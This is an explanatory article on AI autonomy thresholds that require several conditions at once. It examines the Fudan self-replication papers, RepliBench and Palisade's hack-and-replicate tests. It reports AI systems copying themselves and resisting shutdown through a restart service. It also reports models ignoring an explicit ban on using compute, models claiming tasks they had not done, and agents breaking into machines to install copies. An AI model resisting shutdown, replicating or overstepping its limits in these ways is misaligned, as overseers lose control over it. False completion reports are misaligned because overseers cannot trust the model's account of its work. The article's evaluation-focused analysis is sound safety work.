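# AI autonomy thresholds that require several conditions at once

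## What it means for conditions to be required together

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that requires a response, such as stronger safeguards, a halt to a release or a report to a government. Companies that build the most capable AI systems began publishing these thresholds in late 2023, and the European Union and California have since written related duties into law. Many thresholds for AI autonomy, roughly how far a system acts without people, list several conditions. A system crosses a conjunctive threshold only if it meets every condition. For example, a system that can copy its own files to another computer but cannot obtain a computer by itself meets one condition of a typical definition of self-replication and fails another. Reports often present this partial satisfaction as crossing the threshold.

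The term "capability threshold" is not quite settled. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts using a definition that combined a model's capabilities with the adequacy of its safeguards, but noted that other practitioners use the term for capabilities alone. A developer can bring a dangerous model back below the threshold by improving its safeguards only if the definition includes them. Otherwise, the model stays above the threshold, and the developer is expected to improve the safeguards in response. Company policies typically define thresholds by capabilities alone. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body of large AI developers, describes developers first asking whether a model has an "enabling" capability and only then whether safeguards make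 further training or release acceptable. The Forum adds that the presence of the capability does not guarantee harm, but marks a phase of higher risk in which the developer has to examine the model more closely.

### Three kinds of list

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, which a model reaches only if it has enough of both abilities that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model that can identify its setting in detail but cannot evade a simple monitor does not reach the level.

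A disjunctive threshold ("A or B or C") requires only one of its conditions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which has two branches joined by "or". A model meets the first if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It meets the second if it can devise a new kind of attack and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Within each branch, all the conditions must be met, so a model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them does not meet the first. Definitions in use often nest like this, so a reader has to work out which words each "and" and "or" connects.

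Google's looser list is a weighed list, meaning that a decision-maker considers its factors together and no factor is required or decisive by rule. Once a model has reached one of Google's misuse levels, the company judges the remaining risk from factors such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what comparable public models already offer and how often related incidents have happened. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. That seems hard to avoid with a weighed list. An outsider with the test results can check, at least in principle, whether a model has crossed a conjunctive threshold, but can only ask whether a decision based on a weighed list was reasonable.

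### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if no system can cross the threshold without meeting it. Conditions are jointly sufficient if any system that meets all of them crosses the threshold. In a well-made conjunctive definition, each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient.

Google DeepMind aimed at something like this in the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024. The company identified the main paths through which a model could cause harm and defined its critical levels as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps that phrase but specifies "foreseeable" paths and "severe" harm. It was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

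Taken literally, "minimal" means that every capability on the list is necessary and that together they are sufficient. But a set of capabilities is only minimal for a particular route to harm. If two routes lead to the same harm, a capability that is necessary on one may be irrelevant on the other, in which case it is not a necessary condition of the harm. One remedy is to define a separate level for each route. The 2024 version did this for biological weapons, with one level for helping amateurs and another for helping experts.

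How much does a single met condition show? Write T for "the system has crossed the threshold" and A for one necessary condition. Since T never holds without A, the probability of a crossing once A is known is

P(T given A) = P(T) / P(A).

Learning that a required condition A holds never lowers the probability that a system has crossed the threshold, because the update divides that probability by P(A), which is at most 1. The more doubt there was about A, the more the probability rises. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that a system has crossed. If the observer gave A a 90% chance, learning that it holds raises the 30% to about 33%. If the observer gave A only a 60% chance, the 30% becomes 50%. A partial result is therefore evidence of a crossing, but the conditions a system meets early tend to be the ones most people expected it to meet, and those raise the estimate least.

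### Claiming a crossing and ruling one out

Claiming that a system has crossed a conjunctive threshold requires support for every condition, while denying it requires only one condition that the system reliably fails to meet. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has good reason to start with the condition that looks hardest for the system. A reliable failure there is enough for a rule-out, which is a finding that the system has not crossed the threshold because it lacks at least one necessary condition.

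Showing that a model dependably fails is harder than it sounds. A model may fail because the evaluator gave it a poor scaffold (the software around a language model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps). For this reason, Google in 2024 counted any capability that reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning or scaffolding would bring out. Small samples are also a problem. Eide and Holt (2026), in *CRAB-H*, a draft scheme for certifying hospital robots, point out that zero failures in 20 trials are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. The same calculation applies when a system fails every trial. A system that succeeds on one attempt in seven will fail all 20 trials in about one test out of 20, yet it is likely to succeed eventually if it can retry freely in the world.

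Ruling out a threshold also establishes less than people assume. Google deems a model that reaches none of its levels acceptable for further development and deployment, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. That inference is only as good as the list of levels. Real progress on the parts is also possible when the whole is ruled out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest frontier model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it also finds that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Reporting only one of these findings would mislead readers.

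The word "and" becomes ambiguous after a negation, as in the US Supreme Court case *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). A federal statute lets judges sentence some drug offenders below the mandatory minimum if the defendant "does not have" more than four criminal-history points, a prior three-point offence, "and" a prior two-point violent offence. Pulsifer had the first two but not the violent offence, and he argued that only the full combination disqualified him. The Court held, by six votes to three, that any one of the items disqualifies a defendant. One of its reasons was that a three-point offence and a two-point offence already add up to five points, which would make the four-point item redundant on Pulsifer's reading. A statement in an evaluation report that a model "does not have A, B and C" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the model lacks all three abilities or only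 that it lacks the full combination. In the second case, the model may be just one ability short of the threshold, while a model that lacks all three is probably much further off.

### One system in one setting

When a threshold for an AI system requires several conditions together, a single system must meet all of them. Suppose one company's model finds a flaw in a bank's software during a test, and another company's model, in a separate test, moves money without setting off an alarm. These results show that AI can do each of these things, but not that any one system can do both.

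Reynolds (2026) makes this point more generally in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Two inferences can each have good support while the step joining them has none, because the system, population, conditions, outcome or period changed in between. He quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who wrote in 2013 that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not compensate for weakness in another. Reynolds adds that we must first establish whether the parts form a chain at all. His example comes from legal research, where vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

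Results from a single model can also fail the requirement if the evaluator switched off the safeguards for one test but not another, or used a newer version or different tools. A component test examines one condition or step on its own, often from a clean start that the evaluator has prepared. An end-to-end test makes one system complete the whole chain in a single run, with its own earlier mistakes still in place, so only this kind of test directly shows that the conditions hold together.

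"One system" can include several models if someone has connected them and runs them as a unit. Google expects any large acceleration of AI research to come from systems of models integrated with workflows. Models that different laboratories have only tested separately do not count as one system.

### A worked example

If a threshold has four conditions, an evaluator might run one system 100 times and find that it meets the first in 90 runs, the second in 80, the third in 70 and the fourth in 60. The average pass rate is 75%, which can make the system seem close to meeting the threshold.

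Suppose a system meets four conditions in 90, 80, 70 and 60 of 100 runs. If the conditions are statistically independent, the rate of meeting all four in the same run is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%. If they are not independent, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. It is 60% if all the other failures occur in the 40 runs where the system fails the hardest condition. It is 0% if the 10, 20, 30 and 40 failures, which add up to 100, each occur in a different run, because every run then contains one failure.

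| Rule applied to the same 100 runs | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions in the same run | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| At least one condition | 99.8% | 90% | 100% |
| Average of the four pass rates | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The average is the same in every case, so it doesn't show whether the successes coincide. Finding that out requires running the whole task. The joint rate might be above 30%, because a run that goes well on one step may go well on the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that human abilities tend to rise and fall together. The rate might also be lower, for instance if the care needed to avoid detection uses up the time needed to finish.

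When steps come in sequence, multiplying their probabilities can give an exact result even if the steps are not independent. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack as an "AND-gate" and multiply the probability of each phase given that all earlier phases have succeeded. In the example, if 80% is the success rate at each step among runs that passed all the earlier ones, then the chance of completing the whole sequence is 30%. Tests that start each component from a clean state do not measure those conditional rates. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation across stages.

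A compensatory score is a total or average in which strength on one condition makes up for weakness on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) contains a short proof that any weighted average can rank a system higher even though it is worse on the dimension that matters most. For example, with four equal weights, a system that scores 100, 100, 100 and 0 averages 75 and ranks above a system that scores 70 on everything, even if the zero is on an essential condition. The paper concludes that a composite score can rank systems that have already met the essential requirements, but should not decide whether they have met them.

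Some designs fall between averaging scores and requiring every condition to be met. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a geometric mean (with four equally weighted scores, the fourth root of their product), which drops faster than an ordinary average when one score is low. Scores of 100, 100, 100 and 10 have an ordinary average of 77.5 and a geometric mean of about 56. That is still fairly high for a system with a serious weakness, and the proposal adds separate rules that block a release outright, including when evidence on a required dimension is missing. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional office work, is stricter. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion, such as using the right discount rate in a financial model, scores zero however well it is written. Answers that pass every mandatory criterion score between 0.40 and 1.0, depending on their quality.

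Educational testing has long made the same distinction. Under a compensatory rule, a candidate's total score decides the result, while under a conjunctive rule, the candidate must pass each part. A driving test is conjunctive if a perfect score on the theory paper does not make up for a failed road test. Which rule makes fewer mistakes is an empirical question that seems to be unanswered for AI skills at work. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests of how competently people use generative AI, describes a non-compensatory rule as a design option but found no study comparing it with weighted totals for workplace placement.

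### When the tests make mistakes

So far the example has assumed that the evaluator can always tell whether a condition holds. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and how the list combines its conditions determines which kind of error accumulates.

If a system meets all four conditions of a threshold, and each condition has a test that detects it 90% of the time, all four tests will come back positive with probability 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, assuming the tests err independently. An evaluator who requires four positives will therefore miss about a third of true crossings. When one positive is enough, the risk is false alarms. If a system meets none of the conditions and each test has a 10% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is also about a third. To reduce either the miss rate or the false alarm rate to 10%, each test's error rate would have to fall to about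 2.6%.

The conjunctive rule compensates by limiting the risk of wrongly concluding that all the conditions are met. The intersection-union test in statistics relies on the same property. To establish that several claims are all true, a researcher tests each at, say, the 5% level and accepts the joint claim only if every test succeeds. The risk of wrongly accepting the joint claim then stays at or below 5%, with no correction for the number of tests, because a false joint claim has at least one false component, and that component's test would have to err. For claims based on partial satisfaction, the relevant case in the example is a system that meets three of the conditions and lacks the fourth. It will pass all four tests about 7% of the time, and never more than 10%, however the test results are correlated.

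Drug trials with co-primary endpoints must succeed on all of them. Regulators have traditionally wanted trials of Alzheimer's drugs to show a benefit on cognition and also on daily functioning or overall condition, and a trial that succeeds on only one of the two has failed. Requiring both reduces the trial's statistical power. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each real benefit, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both when the two are independent, so sponsors enrol more patients.

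If an evaluator runs four tests on a system that has crossed the threshold and treats any negative as decisive, the roughly one-third chance of missing the crossing is also the chance of wrongly clearing the system. If the evaluator repeats each failed test and accepts only a second negative, the risk falls to about 4%, assuming that errors on the two attempts are independent. If the original failure came from a bad scaffold, repeating the test with the same scaffold will not help.

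### Capability, autonomy and permission

Lists of conditions for AI autonomy often mix three properties. Capability is what a system can do. Autonomy is how far it acts without people. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance and treat it as one of five dimensions on which systems differ by degree. Permission is what people allow the system to access, such as accounts, networks, money or machinery.

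A system can easily meet one condition without meeting the others. A car can steer, brake and change lanes by itself and still fail a legal test of self-driving because a person has to watch the road. In Eide and Holt's scheme, a hospital robot might deliver meals and help patients out of bed, and the evidence that it can do a task is separate from the authorisation to do it. Certification requires a pass on every critical ability that evaluators can score reliably. Where they cannot agree on how to score an ability, the scheme makes authorisation depend on human oversight or a restricted environment. The scheme is a proposal, and Eide and Holt have not yet evaluated a robot with it, but separating evidence from authorisation is useful well beyond hospitals.

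When a threshold requires several conditions at once, how long a system can be ruled out depends on which condition it fails. If it lacks an ability, the finding may hold until the next model or a better scaffold. If it lacks only a payment account, the finding holds until somebody provides one, which could be the same day. A test that gives a model credentials and open network access may show that the model has a capability, but not that a customer's copy could use it.

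### Two ways for a list to be wrong

A threshold that requires several conditions at once can leave out one that is needed. Its conditions are then not jointly sufficient, so a system can meet all of them without having the ability the threshold is meant to indicate. A threshold can also include a condition that is not needed, and a system that has the ability can then fail to meet it.

"Autonomy level 1" in Google's 2024 framework shows how easily a threshold can include an unnecessary condition. A model reached that level if it could autonomously acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself "on hardware it rents". Read literally, this excludes a model that runs its copies on hijacked computers, even though those copies would be at least as worrying. The current framework has no separate autonomy domain, so this wording no longer affects whether a model reaches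 a threshold.

To test for surplus conditions, Eide and Holt asked whether removing each dimension from their scheme would leave a gap that no remaining dimension could fill. *KWBench* ties every mandatory criterion to a specific failure with a real consequence. One can check for omissions by imagining a system that meets every condition on the list and asking what could still stop it.

Whether it is worse to omit a necessary condition or add an unnecessary one depends on the threshold's purpose. If crossing the threshold triggers safeguards, a missing condition leads a developer to apply them before they are needed, while an unnecessary one leaves a dangerous system without them. If crossing it is an achievement that a company would like to announce, a missing condition lets the company announce it too early, while an unnecessary one denies the system credit it has earned. In a disjunctive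 list, where any one condition is enough, the effects reverse, so a missing condition leaves dangerous systems without safeguards and an unnecessary one causes false alarms.

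## The 2024 claim that AI had crossed the self-replication red line

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available language models could make working copies of themselves. Their paper was titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. There is little reason to doubt that the copying happened. Whether it supports the title's claim depends on which conditions self-replication should require, and critics think the paper's definition leaves out the ones that are hard to meet.

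### Where the red line came from

The red line comes from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

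IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. Under the first, no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement provides no test for whether a line has been crossed. It calls for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there is a meaningful risk of a crossing, so anyone claiming a crossing in 2024 first had to supply a definition.

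OpenAI had already put self-replication in the top risk level of its framework in 2023, with more conditions attached. One way for a model to reach that level was to be able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction". Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) quote this wording in their follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. In the 2024 paper, they shorten it to "self-replication with minimal human instruction", which omits the conditions that the model be profitable and operate in the wild.

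### Two models, ten trials each

Pan and colleagues define self-replication by four conditions, all of which must be met. A running AI must create another AI with the same functionality, the new AI must stay alive afterwards, it must be separate from the original, and the system must do all of this without human interference. The first condition rules out installing a weaker model, and the second rules out merely copying files.

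The group tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that make up each model. If a model runs only on a company's servers, a copy would still depend on those servers and could not meet the separateness condition. The researchers placed each model in a scaffold that let it type commands into a computer. Before each action, the model had to write down what it understood, what it lacked, what it had learned and its next three steps. The researchers then told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and left it alone.

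Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. Neither model refused. The work sometimes took more than 30 steps. In one failed run, the system shut down its own model because it suspected a conflict between programs. Llama sometimes started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's language model. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of each success rate (the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen), but a few clean successes are enough to show that the systems can do the task.

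The Fudan group followed OpenAI and Google's general method of putting a model in a scaffold, giving it a task and observing it, but the two companies had reported much weaker results. The group suspects that the companies failed to get the most out of their models. It may be right, but both sets of results could easily be right too, because the tasks differed. One of OpenAI's tasks required a server that checked its users through the Bitcoin network, and one of Google's required the agent to install a different model on a rented cloud machine. The Fudan systems had to reproduce a setup that was already working.

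In the 2025 follow-up, the group tested 32 systems ten times each on copying themselves into a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves like a small computer. Pan and colleagues report that 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once, although elsewhere they put the number at nine. Success rose with general ability (correlation 0.69), and a 14-billion-parameter model that can run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded in three of its ten trials. Some of the other 21 systems could probably copy themselves too, because a system that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten trials in a row about 35% of the time.

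### The paper's own four conditions

The 2024 experiment mostly succeeded by its own definition. It was also an end-to-end test, which is stronger evidence than a set of component tests.

The copy ran the same weights and scaffold code as the original, so it should have had the same functionality. The direct checks of this were weak. In the 2025 trials, a tester sent the copy a greeting to see whether it responded, which a much weaker model could have done. Better evidence comes from a side experiment in 2024, in which the researchers told a system to copy itself and then tell the copy to do the same. They report successes with both models but give no success rate. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later built a test that checks whether the copy can do the original's task.

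A response at the end of a trial also shows that the copy was running at that moment, but not how long it would have kept running.

Separateness is the least well supported of the four conditions. The group says it first ran the experiment on two computers joined by a local network, and that the copy worked on the second machine. For safety, the group then moved the experiment to one isolated machine, where it collected the 50% and 90% figures. In those trials the original and the copy were separate programs on the same computer, so switching that computer off would have ended both. In the follow-up, Pan and colleagues distinguish independence of processes, software and hardware, and the 2024 figures establish the first of these.

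People built the scaffold, put the weights in the system's working folder and gave the order to replicate, but nobody stepped in after that. The condition of no human interference is met if it covers only what happens after the order, as it does in the paper.

### Approval and assistance

IDAIS's wording is harder to satisfy, because the researchers had plainly approved the copying. They had asked for it.

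The phrase "without explicit human approval and assistance" is ambiguous in the same way as the sentencing law in *Pulsifer*, because its "and" follows a negation. On one reading, a system may copy itself only if people both approve and help, so a system that copies itself with approval but without help has crossed the line. The Fudan systems did this, provided that supplying a computer and a complete set of files does not count as help. On the other reading, a system crosses the line only if people neither approve nor help, so a copy made to order never crosses it. Other versions of the line depend only on permission, and an experimenter's order is permission by any ordinary standard. Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul warned of replication "without explicit human approval or permission", as Pan and colleagues quote them, and the World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication"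 as an example of what a red line should rule out.

The best defense of the claim is that IDAIS drew its line around what a system is "able" to do, and an order does not give a model an ability it lacks. A system that copies itself when a researcher asks could presumably also do so when a criminal asks, or when it reads a hidden instruction on a web page, a route that Pan and colleagues mention. The companies' evaluators also set the task themselves, so if an order from a person disqualified the result, no such test could find a crossing. This defense seems right about the skill of copying. But people who withhold approval usually also withhold access, and nobody in the experiment tried to stop the models from doing anything.

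The follow-up includes one attempt to test for self-replication without ordering it. The researchers had a system read a notice that a new version would permanently replace it, and asked it to maintain its "persistent operation" during the upgrade. It copied itself to another server. This is a single example with one model, and asking a system to keep running comes close to suggesting that it copy itself.

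Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory argue in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that success at replication is a poor measure of risk, because risk arises only when ability, environment and intent are all present. They tested 21 models without telling them to replicate. In one task, models had to keep an online service fast as demand changed, which they could do by starting more copies of themselves. Qwen2.5 72B added copies in all ten trials and made too many every time. Llama 3.1 70B added copies in seven trials and never made too many. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 added copies in all ten but never made too many, so a success rate alone would not distinguish it from Qwen.

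Zhang and colleagues also forbade four of the models to use the system's computing resources, which comes closest to testing copying without approval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies every time, and the newer Qwen3 32B did so in 90% of trials. These models ignored an explicit ban, which is worrying. But the instructions deliberately conflicted, and "copying" meant adding instances with a standard control that the operators had provided. The result is weak evidence of whether a model could copy itself out of a system that people had locked.

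### What the definition leaves out

Critics say that even if the Fudan systems met all four conditions, they could still be far from spreading on their own, because the four together are not sufficient for the danger that the red line is about.

The experiment did not test one condition, which is obtaining protected weights. The Fudan systems started in a folder that contained their own weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, out of the models' reach, so those models would have to obtain their weights before they could replicate. The word "frontier" in the title is therefore an overstatement, and the paper describes the two models it tested as weaker than the companies' flagships. This objection does not apply to Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

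The bigger gap is that the Fudan systems did not have to find a computer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the broader idea of "autonomous replication and adaptation". As Pan and colleagues summarise it, a system has to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. METR does not require a system to steal its own weights. The Fudan systems did part of the third item and, on a small scale, the fourth. In 2024 they used the computer they were already on, and in 2025 the instruction included the credentials for a new container. The follow-up calls this step "resource acquisition", which overstates it, because both the container and the credentials were supplied.

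The researchers acknowledged this in 2024 and left the wider version to future work. In 2025 they argued that acquiring resources and self-replicating are different abilities, and that users increasingly give agents access to other devices anyway, or leave passwords where an agent can read them. That is a fair defence of measuring copying by itself. It does not support the 2024 abstract's claim that a possible outcome is "an uncontrolled population of AIs", because a population can only grow while it keeps getting machines. The researchers used eight data-centre chips in a setup that could run two full-precision systems at once.

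In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published a test in which agents had to break into the next computer before copying themselves onto it. The success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The researchers had told the models to replicate and had made the target machines deliberately weak. Closed models could not reach their own weights, so they copied and launched Qwen's instead, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Unlike the Fudan tests, the Palisade test required agents to break into another machine, but it did not require closed models to copy their own weights.

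The last missing condition is surviving shutdown, and both Fudan papers touch on it. In 2024 the researchers added code that detected a shutdown signal and ordered the system to copy itself first, so the idea of escaping came from them. In 2025 they told a system to prevent its own program from being killed. The system set up a background service that restarted the program when the researchers tried to kill it by hand, though they ran this test only once. An operator who controls the machine could still remove the service or cut the power. A copy that spreads also has to go unnoticed, and security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably look suspicious.

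Copying may also be too easy to serve as a red line. An ordinary computer virus could carry a language model and leave a live, separate and fully working copy on every machine it reached, without the model contributing anything. In the Fudan trials, however, the models worked out how to copy themselves without instructions, and when something failed they usually found another way. In one run, three standard tools for checking network ports were missing, so the model spent about seven rounds writing and fixing a replacement. This problem-solving is a real step towards the broader ability, and it deserved attention in 2024, when the companies were reporting that their models could not manage even some of the parts.

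### The headlines and what followed

Headlines in early 2025 left out that the models had been told to replicate, even where the articles reported it. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* called this "a milestone that has experts terrified" in its headline, but the article quoted no outside expert. It did say that the paper had not been peer reviewed. TweakTown's headline, *Experts left terrified after AI self-replicates without human assistance*, is accurate about the minutes after the instruction but misleading about everything before it. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* (2025) had a similar headline, but the article reported that "the AI models followed orders when cloning themselves".

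Some coverage mixed up the experiments. AIwire's *AI Scientists From China Warn AI Has Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2025) said that the researchers had instructed the models to clone themselves "in the event of a shutdown", then gave the 50% and 90% figures. Those figures come from the main trials, in which the models were simply told to copy themselves and faced no shutdown. Readers could easily have concluded that the models had escaped shutdown most of the time. A University of Maryland explainer, *Robots are not taking over yet*, tried to reassure people who had seen such headlines.

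The paper was alarming even before journalists covered it. In their abstract, Pan and colleagues warned that AI systems would "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings" if people remained unaware of the risk. The paper's title says that AI systems have crossed the self-replication red line but doesn't mention that people had set the task.

Neither paper seems to have passed peer review. Co-author Yihe Fan's CV from June 2026 still lists both as preprints. The later experiments make the basic result more believable, since other groups have also watched models start working copies, but they changed the task, so they did not repeat the Fudan protocol. They also have not settled who was first. In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, Min (2026) reported for Euronews that the Palisade study was said to be the first known demonstration of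 autonomous self-replication, but the Fudan group had claimed a first of its own 17 months earlier. The two claims are compatible only because Palisade's definition required breaking into another computer and Fudan's did not.

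## RepliBench: measuring self-replication one component at a time

The Fudan group had models complete a short version of self-replication in one run. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues that covers most of what an AI agent would need to spread across the internet but tests each part separately. They concluded that the frontier models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, even though the best one did well on three-quarters of the task families.

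### Four domains and 86 tasks

To decide what to test, the team adapted fault tree analysis, a method that engineers use to work backwards from a failure to the smaller events that would cause it. They started from an AI agent replicating in the wild and kept splitting the requirements until each was small enough to test. This produced four domains:

- Obtaining resources means getting the money or computing power to run new copies.
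- Obtaining weights means extracting the model's own weights from wherever its developer keeps them.
- Replicating onto compute means installing a working copy on a new machine.
- Persistence means keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control for long periods.

AISI treats all four as necessary, so its definition is conjunctive. It is also much more demanding than Fudan's, because it includes obtaining protected weights, finding a computer and surviving attempts at removal, which critics said were missing from the Fudan paper.

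The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 task families. The abstract on AISI's website gives 201 families, probably because a footnote mark ran into the number, but the scores are out of 20. AISI's *RepliBench* announcement gives 65 tasks in one place and 86 in another.

In one task family, the agent signs up for a cloud computing account, including simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it has to move a set of weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. In the "recursive replication" family, the agent has to copy itself across a network, and the test checks whether the copy can do the same. AISI ran all the tests in a sealed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where it could. This made the tests safe to run but easier than the real tasks.

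The headline results use pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This measure is lenient, since a 50% pass@10 on a single task corresponds to succeeding on only about 7% of attempts. Suppose replication took four steps of that difficulty, one from each domain, with independent outcomes. An agent with ten tries at each step would complete all four about once in 16 runs, while an agent with one try at each would do so about once in 50,000. The number of tries an agent gets depends on the step. It may be able to fail several times at a sign-up page, but if somebody catches it moving weights, it probably won't get another chance.

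### Many successes and no credible threat

Black and colleagues tested five frontier models, though AISI's announcement gives the number as seven and charts the best five. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest variants, it did so in only nine.

Models did well where the interface was well defined. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They could also write self-spreading programs and extract weights under simple security, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simplified version of the "know your customer" check, which financial companies use to verify the identity of new customers. They also struggled to extract weights under more realistic security and to set up robust copies from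 scratch that would keep running.

These failures are the basis for "no credible threat". If all four domains are necessary and models fail at important parts of them, then an agent probably can't replicate itself. AISI wrote in its announcement that models that can't perform all the tasks "likely can't autonomously replicate", but that success on every task would not guarantee that a model could. AISI had in mind inability-based safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing.

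The count of 15 out of 20 doesn't measure how close models are to self-replication, because the next model might succeed at the five remaining families or models might keep failing at them for years. Black and colleagues thought early success more likely, and warned that the full ability could soon emerge through progress in the weak areas "or with human assistance". For example, a human accomplice could pass the identity check for a model that can't pass it alone.

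### What a low score rules out

A low score may not reflect the best a model can do. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. Some refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. These all count as failures, but a model that declines to do something may still be able to do it. Scores also depend on the scaffold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes separate tests of hacking ability in which two weeks of concentrated work on the scaffold raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

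A failed task also matters less if an agent can get around it. The identity check is the clearest example. AISI claims only that models would face serious barriers to the traditional financial system without human help. An agent that holds cryptocurrency may not need a bank account, and one that breaks into other people's computers may not need money at all. Likewise, a failure to extract protected weights is little evidence that an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, could not replicate.

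Two of the four domains are much less of an obstacle for an open-weight agent that steals its computing power. Persistence is harder to do without, because a copy has to keep its machine at least long enough to make another copy. I would base the 2025 rule-out mostly on persistence, rather than on the identity check that AISI's announcement illustrates with pictures of crude fake ID cards.

### From under 5% to over 60%

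The *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models had passed 60%. AISI does not appear to have updated these figures in 2026.

AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world. An agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing, and the tasks are simplified versions of those actions. The 60% is also an average across domains. The best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install copies and keep them running, so their average scores could rise a long way even if they stayed weak at these later stages. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself.

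The 60% figure measures only ability, not whether a model would try to replicate itself. The *Trends Report* describes self-replication as models copying themselves without an explicit prompt, but in RepliBench the evaluators assign the tasks. AISI reports no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

Combining steps can be difficult even for a model that can do them separately. In another AISI test, models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA, but struggled to design one from start to finish, for example because they put the sequences in the wrong order.

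### Whole chains in 2026

The Palisade experiment directly tested whether agents could combine the steps of self-replication, by requiring them to break into a machine before copying a model onto it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) recorded four milestones for the break-in and four for the copying, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. For four of those eight milestones, the table gives the share of runs that reached each one, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. When Claude was the agent, it copied Qwen rather than itself.

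| Model | Full control of the target | Weights copied | Copy started | Copy responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. The average success rate per step is even more misleading for Opus 4.5. It was 86% across the eight steps, counting only the runs that reached each step, but only 16% of runs succeeded overall, mostly because the copy often failed to respond at the end.

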